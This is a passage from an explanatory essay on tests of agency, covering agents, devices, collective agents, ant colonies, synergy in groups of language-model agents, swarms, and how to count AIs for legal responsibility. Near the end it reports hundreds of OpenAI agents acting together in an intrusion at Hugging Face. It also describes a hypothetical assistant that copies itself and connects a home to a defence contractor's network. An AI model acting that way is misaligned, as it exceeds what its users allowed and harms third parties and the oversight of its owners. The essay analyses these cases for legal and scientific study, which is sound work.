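Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals considered. $M_d$ is the corresponding probability under the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. Described as an agent, it could have one of four goals, each to reach a different balloon. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability each kind of description gave to the triangle's path. Lower is better, and a difference of 7 means that the better description gave the path about 1,000 times as much probability.

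| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Under this method, a system can act inefficiently and still count as an agent. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The triangle that turned from one balloon to another counted as an agent only because the researchers allowed goals to change along the way. With a fixed goal, it scored 92.1 as an agent, which was worse than its score as a device.

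The method gave a 92% probability that the triangle that moved at random was a device, although neither description fitted it well. The method can show only which of the two descriptions is better. For the path along the walls, Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule for turning removes the impression that the triangle wants to avoid walls. However, every goal on their list was a balloon, so the agent description never had a fair chance of explaining this path.

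Allowing more rules also creates a problem. If a device can follow any computer program, the program can contain a goal and a planner that works out how to reach it. The device description then needs to be at most the planner's length longer than the agent description, so the evidence for agency has a limit, however long the observer watches. As one remedy, Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs for the time they take to run.

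### A goal that fits everything

A longer list of goals would have to leave some out. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every system fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be understood as having the goal of setting it to 20°. If a system's utility is constant, so that it values all outcomes equally, then anything it does maximises its utility, and this is true even of a rock.

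The calculation by Orseau and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. A triangle that valued all outcomes equally could make any of the four moves, so each has a probability of one in four. This gives a score of 34.7 for the 25 steps in circles, much worse than the device's 18.0.

But a constant utility fits random movement very well. If it had been a fifth goal on the list, the random path would have scored about 140.2 as an agent, slightly better than its 141.6 as a device, so the randomly moving triangle would probably have counted as an agent. A method that compares predictions therefore still needs a rule that excludes empty goals.

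### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is perfect for stopping the water. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

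Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p$ and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

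With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, this is 70%, compared with 30% for going left. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that $q = 0.1$, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. With both changes, it should go right again.

The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials. Otherwise, its failure to adapt would show only that it didn't know about the change.

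Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives it cheese wherever it ends up, a mouse that wants cheese should stop adjusting to the ice, because reaching a particular square was only a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice of direction have no effect. If the mouse still changed direction whenever the cheese moved, perhaps because the smell made it dizzy, it would not be doing so to get the cheese. This check also deals with constant utility, because a system that values all outcomes equally has no reason to respond when its actions start to have different effects.

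Kenton and colleagues prove that a full set of such experiments identifies every decision and goal in a system. The proof assumes that agents always choose the best available policy and that experimenters can alter every part of the system separately. Nobody can do this with a plasmodium, but a single well-chosen change can still be informative.

### Within a lifetime or over generations

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it responds to the temperature but not to a change in what its actions do. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. If the designers had known about the new heater, however, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns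 a policy from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because the policy no longer changes.

Evolution produced organisms' responses, so the same distinction applies to them. Suppose a chemical that bacteria swim towards starts to come with poison instead of food. A bacterium with a fixed response would swim towards it and die. Over many generations, bacteria that avoided the chemical would leave more descendants, and the typical response would change. The population together with natural selection therefore passes the test, even though the individual fails it. A bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism might also pass to some extent within its own lifetime, if it stopped following a substance that no longer fed it.

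Counting changes over generations makes the test very permissive. A tortoise's shell would also become thicker or thinner over generations if predators changed, but nobody thinks the tortoise decides how thick its shell is. The lifetime version is more useful for deciding whether an individual is an agent, but it is strict. Habituation is not enough to pass, because an organism can habituate to a stimulus regardless of what its response achieves. Salivating at the metronome was not enough for Pavlov's dogs to pass either, because they got their food whether or not they salivated.

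*Stentor* did badly in an experiment similar to this test, because Hinkle and Wood's cells kept swimming downwards even when the exit was at the top of the tube. The box jellyfish did better, because it began to steer away from the bars after colliding with the wall. A full test would also include jellyfish that could swim past the bars without hitting anything, and these jellyfish should not learn to avoid the bars. Researchers could also place food beyond the quinine bridge for only some *Physarum* plasmodia. If only those that found food became more willing to cross, their policy would depend on what crossing achieved.

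*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI systems and calls the property it describes functional agency, which does not imply conscious experience. Language-model agents complicate the distinction between training and finished policy. Their weights are fixed, but an agent that reads an error message can learn that a tool no longer works and switch to another. It can therefore pass the test while running, at least for changes it can discover.

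### Blocking the usual route

Chris Fields and Michael Levin use a different experiment, a perturbation test, in which the experimenter blocks the usual route to an outcome and sees whether the system reaches it another way. The idea goes back to the psychologist William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings. When a card covers a magnet, the filings press against the card and never move around its edge, whereas Romeo soon finds a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

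Developing animals provide some examples. Levin and his co-workers produced tadpoles with eyes and other parts of the face in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, many of these organs moved along unusual paths to near their normal positions. If development moved each organ by a fixed amount, the frogs' faces should have been as disordered as the tadpoles'.

*Physarum* also passes a version of the test, since it can get around a U-shaped barrier that blocks the direct route to sugar. But it does so partly by avoiding its own slime, so a simple local rule explains at least part of its success.

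Simple systems can also produce false positives. A dammed stream rises until it flows around the dam, and current in a resistor network takes the remaining paths after someone cuts a wire. To exclude such cases, an experimenter could require the system to move away from the outcome before reaching it. A plasmodium that backs out of the barrier does this, but so does a toy robot programmed to reverse whenever it hits something. The obstacle should therefore also be one that neither evolution nor a designer could have prepared the system for.

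The toy robot shows how the perturbation test differs from Kenton and colleagues' test. A system can get around an obstacle by following a fixed rule that already covers obstacles, so reaching the outcome doesn't prove that its policy has changed. A mouse may also adapt its policy sensibly and still fail to reach the cheese because no other route exists. Experimenters should therefore record what the system does after the perturbation as well as whether it succeeds.

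### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

All of these tests require an observer to decide what to measure. Abel and colleagues argue that this makes agency relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices that the system itself does not settle. They start from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions:

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
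|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What lies inside it | A person who uses a stick may or may not include the stick |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables the causal model contains | One choice of variables may reveal an agent where another does not |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat may or may not want 20° |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy reacts to its input, but the policy itself never changes |

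Kenton and colleagues accept that this point applies to their own test. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, for example, the mouse would appear to value being on a particular square for its own sake. If a model leaves out a decision, the effects of that decision can look like decisions. Kenton and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose variables they know how to measure and alter.

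Some verdicts about agency can still be better than others, even if they depend on a frame of reference. Speed also depends on a frame, but once someone has chosen one, the speed of a train is a matter of fact. Physicists can also convert speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rules for agency, and they describe their argument as purely philosophical, with a formal definition of frames and a proof still to come. To show that the verdict on a particular system is unstable, a critic would have to find two reasonable frames that give different verdicts, which is easy for a thermostat but may be much harder for a mouse.

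Abel and colleagues show that behaviour alone does not determine a system's goals, but their argument also applies more narrowly than they suggest. Barandiaran and colleagues derive an organism's norms from what it needs to maintain itself, so their evidence includes how the organism is built as well as how it behaves. A constant utility function might fit a bacterium's movements, but it would not explain why some of those movements keep the bacterium alive.

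Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose frames by their usefulness, as Dennett did, preferring the one that predicts or explains best. The observer's purposes would still matter, since a neuroscientist and a pest controller want to predict different things about a mouse. But two observers with the same purpose and the same measurements could settle a disagreement by comparing their predictions.

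### When one agent can stand in for a group

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, apply the same approach to groups. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, which replaces the members with one goal-directed agent, predicts what the group does. The simpler model must also predict correctly what happens when someone intervenes, for example by changing the members' rewards. The group needs neither a leader nor a goal that all its members share.

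To compare the two models, researchers need two translations. One, $\tau$, turns a detailed state of the group into a state of the simpler model. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention $y$ on the members into an intervention on the single agent. If $V$ stands for the variables of the detailed model and $V^*$ for those of the simpler one, the requirement is

$$P\big(\tau(V) \mid y\big) = P^*\big(V^* \mid \omega(y)\big)$$

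for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In other words, intervening on the group and then simplifying the result must give the same probabilities as simplifying the intervention first and then running the simpler model.

Their main example is actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning with two parts. The critic forecasts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest forecast. Neither part has the goal of maximising the reward. The critic's only goal is to forecast accurately, and a correct forecast of no reward meets that goal as well as any other correct forecast. The actor's only goal is a high forecast, so it would choose a bad action if the critic mistakenly gave that action the highest forecast.

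Suppose action A leads to a good state 20% of the time and action B 70%. The chance of a reward is 90% in the good state and 10% in the bad one. An accurate critic forecasts $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ for A and $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ for B, so the actor chooses B. If the experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the forecasts become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor chooses A. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities, so the simpler, single-agent model is valid.

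This solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had discussed. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent seems reasonable, but it implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, and in practice the system clearly influences both. Kenton and colleagues suggested a single-agent model as an alternative, but did not show why it was legitimate. However, that model contains no critic, so it cannot be used to predict what will happen if someone tampers with the critic's forecasts.

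### Sharing a goal is not enough

Members with the same goal do not always form a collective agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both, so treating the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The prediction would be correct if each member chose on the assumption that the other would respond in the best way.

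When a person and a robot pursue the same goal, the experimental method of Kenton and colleagues wrongly attributes all their decisions to one agent. They recognise this error and hope to correct it. Ants from one colony may similarly share an interest in the colony's survival, but this alone is not evidence that the colony is an agent.

### Five countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution to allow. If $q$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the world total, a citizen's utility is

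$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers reduced $a$ by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. The simpler model replaced the citizens of each country with a single agent that had a utility function of the same form, so it contained five agents. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences.

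The researchers then tested the model on 500 new interventions, using three voting systems. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, and payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline prediction was that the interventions would change nothing.

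| Voting system | Error of the model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The researchers knew beforehand that the simpler model would be exact under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility function of the same form for the country. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. They had no such guarantee for median voting, so that result is more informative. Under a random dictator, the outcome depends heavily on who wins the draw, and the model is not given that information. If it were, each country would be easy to model as an agent with the dictator's preferences.

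Even the result for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. In the simpler model, a country's pollution is

$$q = \frac{\alpha}{2} - \delta Q$$

where $\alpha$ reflects its taste for pollution and $\delta$ its sensitivity to the world total. The researchers estimated $\delta$ first and let the network choose $\alpha$ for every country after each intervention. But any five pollution levels at all would fit this equation if $\alpha = 2(q + \delta Q)$. The network could therefore succeed simply by learning to predict pollution, even if the countries did not behave like agents.

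A stricter test would let each country's $\alpha$ depend only on changes to its own citizens. When preferences changed abroad, the model would have to predict the country's response from its sensitivity to the world total. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

### Ruling out agency at a higher level

Constant utility is also a problem for groups, because any group maximises it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs in at least two contexts. This excludes the rock but is still too weak. It admits any system that maximises a constant utility and whose policy changes for an irrelevant reason, like the mouse made dizzy by the smell of cheese. Adding Kenton and colleagues' requirement that the policy stop changing when the system's actions have no effect would exclude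 such systems.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, no member ever changes its policy, whatever happens to the rest of the world. Second, the simpler model keeps all the information about the situation to which the members respond. Third, experimenters can produce every change the simpler model describes by intervening on the detailed system. Under these conditions, for example, a thousand thermostats with fixed rules don't become a non-trivial agent by working together.

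The condition about information is necessary because a crude description can make fixed policies appear to change. For example, a swarm of robots might always approach red lights and avoid blue ones. If the simpler model records only whether a light is on, the swarm will appear to change its policy when someone replaces the red lights with blue ones, even though each robot is still following the same rule.

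Whether the proposition applies to language-model agents with a shared record depends on whether researchers count the record as part of the agents' policy or part of their situation. If it is part of the situation, agents with fixed weights follow the same rule whatever the record contains, and the proposition may rule out agency in the group. If it is part of the policy, the policy changes whenever an agent writes to the record, and the proposition does not apply. The same choice arises for people, because a psychologist could treat all of a person's memories as part of the situation and describe the person as following one unchanging rule.

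## Whether a group is one learner and one agent

When an ant colony moves to a new nest faster after practice, the colony may have learned, or only some of its ants may have. The tests for learning and agency can't settle this by themselves, because an experimenter has to choose a system before testing it. Ten people who learn French in different cities also improve as a set, but nobody would call the set a learner, because its members never affect one another. It is less clear how much the members of a group must affect one another before the group counts as one learner or one agent, and a group could be only one of the two.

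### Ants that get faster at moving house

*Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies; the six in *The influence of the few* had 72 to 113 workers each. When a nest becomes uninhabitable, scouts look for other sites, assess them and recruit nestmates to the ones they favour. Workers then carry the brood and some of the adults to the new nest.

Langridge, Franks and Sendova-Franks (2004), in *Improvement in collective performance with experience in ants*, made colonies of the species now called *Temnothorax albipennis* move nests repeatedly. The total time per move fell with repetition. Colonies lost this improvement if the gap between moves was too long, but after several moves they were more likely to keep it for longer. This loss makes it unlikely that the workers had simply matured, because a rest would not reverse maturation. A general rise in excitement would also fade, but the researchers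 report that they ruled this out too.

*Emigration speed and the production of sexuals in colonies of the ant Temnothorax crassispinus* reports that the benefit in the 2004 experiment disappeared when moves were more than six days apart. Yet the colonies it studied, of a related species, found a new nest faster even when the moves were about 11 weeks apart. The laboratory had warmed by about six degrees between moves, which could have made the ants more active. The author considers this explanation unlikely because carrying took as long as before. But heat may affect searching and carrying differently, so ruling it out requires a comparison with colonies that make their first move in equally warm conditions.

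Biro, Sasaki and Portugal (2016) report in *Bringing a Time–Depth Perspective to Collective Animal Behaviour* that discovery, assessment and transport all became faster in the 2004 experiment, but the division of labour between scouts and other workers, or between carriers and the rest, did not change. The colonies therefore had not improved by reorganising their work in either of these ways.

Langridge, Sendova-Franks and Franks marked individual worker ants in a follow-up experiment (*How experienced individuals contribute to an improvement in collective performance in ants*). Carriers that had carried in the previous move started earlier than new carriers and, in most moves, transported more. The first item reached the new nest sooner with each move, and an experienced carrier usually brought it.

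The researchers take this as strong evidence that experience changes the carriers. But some ants may always be quicker to start carrying, and these ants would be among the carriers in every move whether or not they had learned anything. Comparing each ant with its own earlier performance would be better than comparing experienced carriers with new ones, which can't separate the two explanations. The carriers also had fewer adults to carry in later moves, which suggests that changes in the carriers are only part of the explanation. Perhaps more ants had learned to find the nest themselves.

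### Locating what the colony has learned

Removing the experienced carriers before the next move would show how much of the colony's improvement depends on them. If the colony returned to its original speed and a colony that had lost as many inexperienced workers did not, the improvement depended on the experienced carriers. The effect could be large if a few workers matter most. *The influence of the few* describes a stable "oligarchy" that controls the flow of information during house-hunting, so workers in a colony without a central controller may still have very unequal influence.

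This experiment would not show whether the carriers had become better at their own tasks or had adjusted to their nestmates. To find out, researchers could divide a colony in two, let each half practise moving separately and then reunite them. Another colony would make the same number of moves undivided. All the ants would have had similar practice, but only those in the undivided colony would have practised with all their nestmates. If the reunited colony moved as fast as the undivided one, the learning would be in the individual ants. If it moved more slowly, part of the improvement would be in how the ants worked together, which is the most plausible meaning of "the colony has learned". The 2004 paper raises this possibility, but according to Biro and colleagues, nobody has confirmed it.

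A colony could also store information in scent marks. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes a control for this. The researchers let colonies explore a new nest for a week, then removed any ants inside and replaced the nest with an identical, unmarked one. If such a colony still has an advantage over one that has never seen a new nest, the information must be in the ants or in marks outside the nest.

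Biro and colleagues reserve the term collective learning for cases in which animals acting together gain knowledge they could not have gained alone. The ants probably don't qualify, because they seem to learn from their own actions, but homing pigeons may. A pigeon that repeatedly flies home alone settles on a route and eventually stops improving it. If it then flies with a partner that doesn't know the area, the pair can find a more direct route. Young bald ibises are another example. Fourteen human-raised birds with no adult ibises to follow flew in a loose cluster in late July and in a V formation by the end of August. A bird can't learn where to fly in a V without other birds, although stronger flying may account for part of the change.

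This definition concerns how the animals gained their knowledge, so it doesn't make the flock the learner. A tennis player needs an opponent to learn to return a serve, but the player does the learning. An improvement that lasted after a group's members were replaced would be better evidence that the group learns. Groups of language-model agents can pass that test by using a shared written record. Biro and colleagues expect the ants to do worse, because new workers would lack the experience of those they replaced. On present evidence, the colony's performance improves, but the memory traces responsible are mostly in individual ants.

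### Information that no member carries alone

Another approach is to look for synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly but no part carries alone. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, knowing one result leaves the chance that they match at one half, but knowing both results shows whether they match.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to use this idea whenever they claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the states of two parts, and $Y$ something that a researcher wants to predict from them. The information they carry about $Y$ divides into four amounts:

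$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Redundancy, $\text{Red}$, is what either part would provide. $\text{Un}_1$ and $\text{Un}_2$ are what only the first or only the second provides, and $\text{Syn}$ is the synergy. Since each part alone carries its own unique information plus the redundancy, it follows that

$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red}$$

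The first three terms on the right can be measured, but redundancy needs a further definition. A common choice is the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. With this rule, four simple cases give the following results in bits:

| What $Y$ records | First part alone | Second part alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two independent bits match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
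| A bit that both parts have copied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first of two independent bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, two people who toss coins in different towns share no information, yet the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule may be unsuitable in some settings and that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose. The amount of synergy in a system can therefore depend on which definition of redundancy is used, and the data do not determine that choice.

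Synergy is not enough for agency, even when a physical mechanism produces it. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on only when the switches are in the same position. Each switch alone carries no information about the lamp, but the two together carry one bit. The wiring integrates the switches, because the lamp's state depends on both. But the lamp has no goal and does nothing to maintain itself. Two coin tosses also jointly carry one bit about whether they match, but they are not integrated, because only the researcher's choice of what to predict combines them.

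### Ten language models and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and received only feedback on whether the total was too high or too low.

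The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the total is 46 and the target is 50. If all ten agents respond to "too low" by adding 1, the total jumps to 56. If they all then subtract 1, it returns to 46. To reach 50 in steps of 1, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of different sizes, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

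Riedl compared three versions of the instructions, with 200 groups for each. The plain version only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of his measures asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do. If $V_t$ is the error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, measured relative to an equal share of the target, the score is

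$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive score suggests synergy. The score can be negative even when synergy exists, because it subtracts any information shared by all ten agents once per agent. Other measures assessed how well the guesses of three agents predicted the next error, whether all three predicted it better than the best pair did, and whether agents differed consistently from one another.

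| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $S$ above zero across the groups | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the weakest statistical support |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| A third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly | No | No |
| Groups with consistent differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Asking agents to think about the others therefore made the groups more orderly, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three versions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group's members need to work toward the same goal and also contribute different things. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a much smaller one mostly kept swinging between too high and too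 low.

The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many games. Only about 3.5% of individual games scored significantly above shuffled data at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The combined evidence is very strong, and pooling can reveal a weak effect that individual short games are too noisy to show. But it doesn't show that any particular group was integrated.

A positive score can also come from the game itself. Suppose three agents guess high or low at random, then all correct in the direction that the feedback indicates. Whether the next total is too high or too low depends only on what the majority guessed, so the group's error carries one bit about the direction of the next error. Each guess carries about 0.19 bits, so the score is $1 - 3 \times 0.19 = 0.43$. The agents have done nothing to coordinate, but the game has added up their guesses and given them all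 the result. Riedl reports that his results held against a baseline without synergy between agents, so this is probably not the whole explanation, but the example shows why the baseline matters more than the raw score.

Riedl also measured synergy between two agents' present guesses and their joint next guesses. This resembles the last row of the table of bits. Two agents that each repeated their own last guess could score as synergistic without any connection between them. To guard against this, Riedl included tests that keep each agent's own pattern but disrupt the timing between agents. He also repeated the analysis with the rule that takes the smaller amount of information as redundancy, and describes this as conservative because the rule tends to overestimate redundancy. In the equation for synergy, however, a larger value for redundancy gives a larger value for synergy, so the rule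 would tend to overestimate synergy too.

Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition. To find out whether a group behaves as one agent, researchers would have to intervene, as in the test of collective agency by Jørgensen and colleagues. For example, they could swap the meanings of "too high" and "too low" without telling the agents. If everyone followed a fixed rule, the group would move further from the target. If the group worked out the swap and recovered, it would make more sense to describe it as trying to hit the target.

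### The same measure inside a model and between a model and its user

Riedl and Rosas cite the guessing game as confirmation that groups of agents can have emergent properties, by which they mean properties that involve synergy. Since Riedl is an author of both papers, their citation adds no independent evidence. Their other two examples are more relevant here.

The first example of synergy is inside a single language model. Researchers measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text, and found most of it in the model's middle layers. Switching off the synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones. The second example is a person using an AI system. People who worked with an AI improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy even if the AI only reminded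 people of something they already knew.

If synergy were enough to make a system one agent, the attention heads, the group of models and the person with the AI would all qualify. Some of these systems contain others, so a single conversation could involve agents inside agents. That is possible, since a developmental biologist might describe *Physarum* in the same way, but it means synergy can't show which candidate is *the* agent. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine what the parts are, so a researcher has to choose them first, along with the outcome and the timescale.

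### Two million agents that rarely reply

The agents in the guessing game had to take part. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could choose whether to interact. These agents were on Moltbook, a social media platform where more than two million language-model agents post, comment and vote. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, to post tasks with known answers.

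The first and hardest task used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. In the second, one agent posted a school-level maths problem and others posted the necessary facts in separate comments, so anyone solving it had to combine them. In the third, agents had to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number in the thread.

| Task | Posts | Posts with replies from other agents | Result |
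|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a very difficult question | 2,158 | 35 | 4 posts received a correct answer |
| Combine facts from several comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Continue a count | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were correct |

Li and colleagues define collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member would alone. The agents on Moltbook fell far short of this. Two of the models that commonly run them answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the difficult questions when asked directly, while the platform answered 0.19%. Most of the gap arose because over 98% of the questions received no comment.

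Of the 35 questions that received comments, the platform answered four correctly, and the two models answered five and seven. These numbers are too small to show much about whether discussion helps. Li and colleagues also gave the comments to nine models, after removing explicit answers, to see whether they contained useful reasoning. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from three correct answers to five, but in the earlier comparison it had answered five of the same 35 questions correctly without any comments. A change of two answers may therefore be only variation between runs.

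The second task supports a clearer conclusion. Agents could combine information from several others when they tried, since 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were correct, but they seldom tried. Across the platform, even popular posts mostly attracted single replies with no further discussion, which suggests that the disguised posts were not unusual in this respect.

An important limitation of the test is that it compares a model told to answer with agents that were not asked to. People on a social network would also ignore most exam questions, and Li and colleagues did not post the tasks to a human group for comparison. They describe each task as a precondition for the harder ones, but a smaller share of comments succeeded at counting than at combining facts. An agent may see less reason to continue a stranger's count than to solve a stranger's problem. The test is therefore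 better evidence of what the agents on one platform chose to do in early 2026 than of what large groups of agents can do.

Outperforming its best member is also a poor test of whether a group is one agent. If a box weighs 100 kilograms and two people independently guess 90 and 110, their average is better than either guess, but the two may never have met. Conversely, a committee may decide worse than its best member would and still act as a unit. The evidence against treating Moltbook as one agent is that its members hardly respond to one another, so the group has little of the integration that a collective agent requires.

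### What an observer has to know about a swarm

Even when the members of a group move together, it can be unclear what kind of system they form. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down the Chicago River in an annual race, 400 drones that form a picture of a bird in the sky, and a flock of starlings. All three produce a pattern that no member produces alone. Most people call the starlings a swarm but not the ducks. They disagree about the drones, which engineers tend to call a swarm and biologists tend not to.

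Vega and Nowzari propose six conditions for a swarm. It has several members with similar capabilities, and together they produce behaviour that an observer recognises. Each member senses its surroundings and chooses its own action, the members influence one another, and no leader or outside controller directs them. Starlings meet all six conditions, but the ducks and the drones do not, because the ducks drift and the drones in a typical show follow a plan made in advance.

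The conditions are difficult to apply from a distance. Vega and Nowzari imagine six objects moving evenly round a circle. They might be parts of one rigid wheel, separate objects carried by a current, or robots that turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they don't. They might also be robots running a program that engineers wrote to form a circle round a chosen point. The paths are identical in every case, but only the robots with the simple turning rule meet all six conditions. An observer who looks closely enough to see the wheel will also count one object where another observer counts six.

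Vega and Nowzari conclude from this that whether something is a swarm is ultimately subjective and depends on what the observer perceives and knows. That seems too strong. An observer who mistakes a wheel for six robots is wrong, and pushing one of the objects would show it. If the others move rigidly with it, they are parts of a wheel. If they carry on as before, something else is driving them, and if they change course in response, they are interacting. The observer still chooses where to draw the boundary and which differences to ignore, as in other judgements about agency.

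A true swarm need not be one agent, because the conditions for a swarm require only that its members be agents, in the thin sense that they sense and act. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had acted together in an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that July. Coordination on that scale does not show that they formed one agent. Copies of one model with similar instructions may act alike without influencing one another, and agents that exchange messages may be cooperating as separate agents, as people do. The number of agents does not settle the question either, since a group of any size may or may not act as a unit. Whether a group is one agent depends on how the other members respond when some fail or learn something new, and on whether a single goal predicts that response better than many separate goals do.

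### Counting agents to assign responsibility

A court must sometimes decide how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with several smaller agents that later shut down. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one or more of the AIs had connected the house to a defence contractor's network.

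The assistant and its copies could count as eighteen agents, because each has its own task and memory, or as one, because they started out identical. If working towards the same result makes them one agent, the other company's model might be part of it too. Counting each copy separately could mean punishing one that has already shut down, which achieves nothing. Counting them as one because they share a model could mean restricting that model, which would affect everyone who uses it, including people whose assistants did nothing wrong. Grouping AIs by their goals comes closer to what the law needs, but goals are hard to observe and may change during a task.

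Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a person or company that can answer for it. This is often enough to decide who should pay for the damage, without settling whether eighteen copies are one agent. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that the law will need this as well, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their AIs do. A penalty can then deter harm only if it falls on something that will change its behaviour in response. This condition is close to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious.

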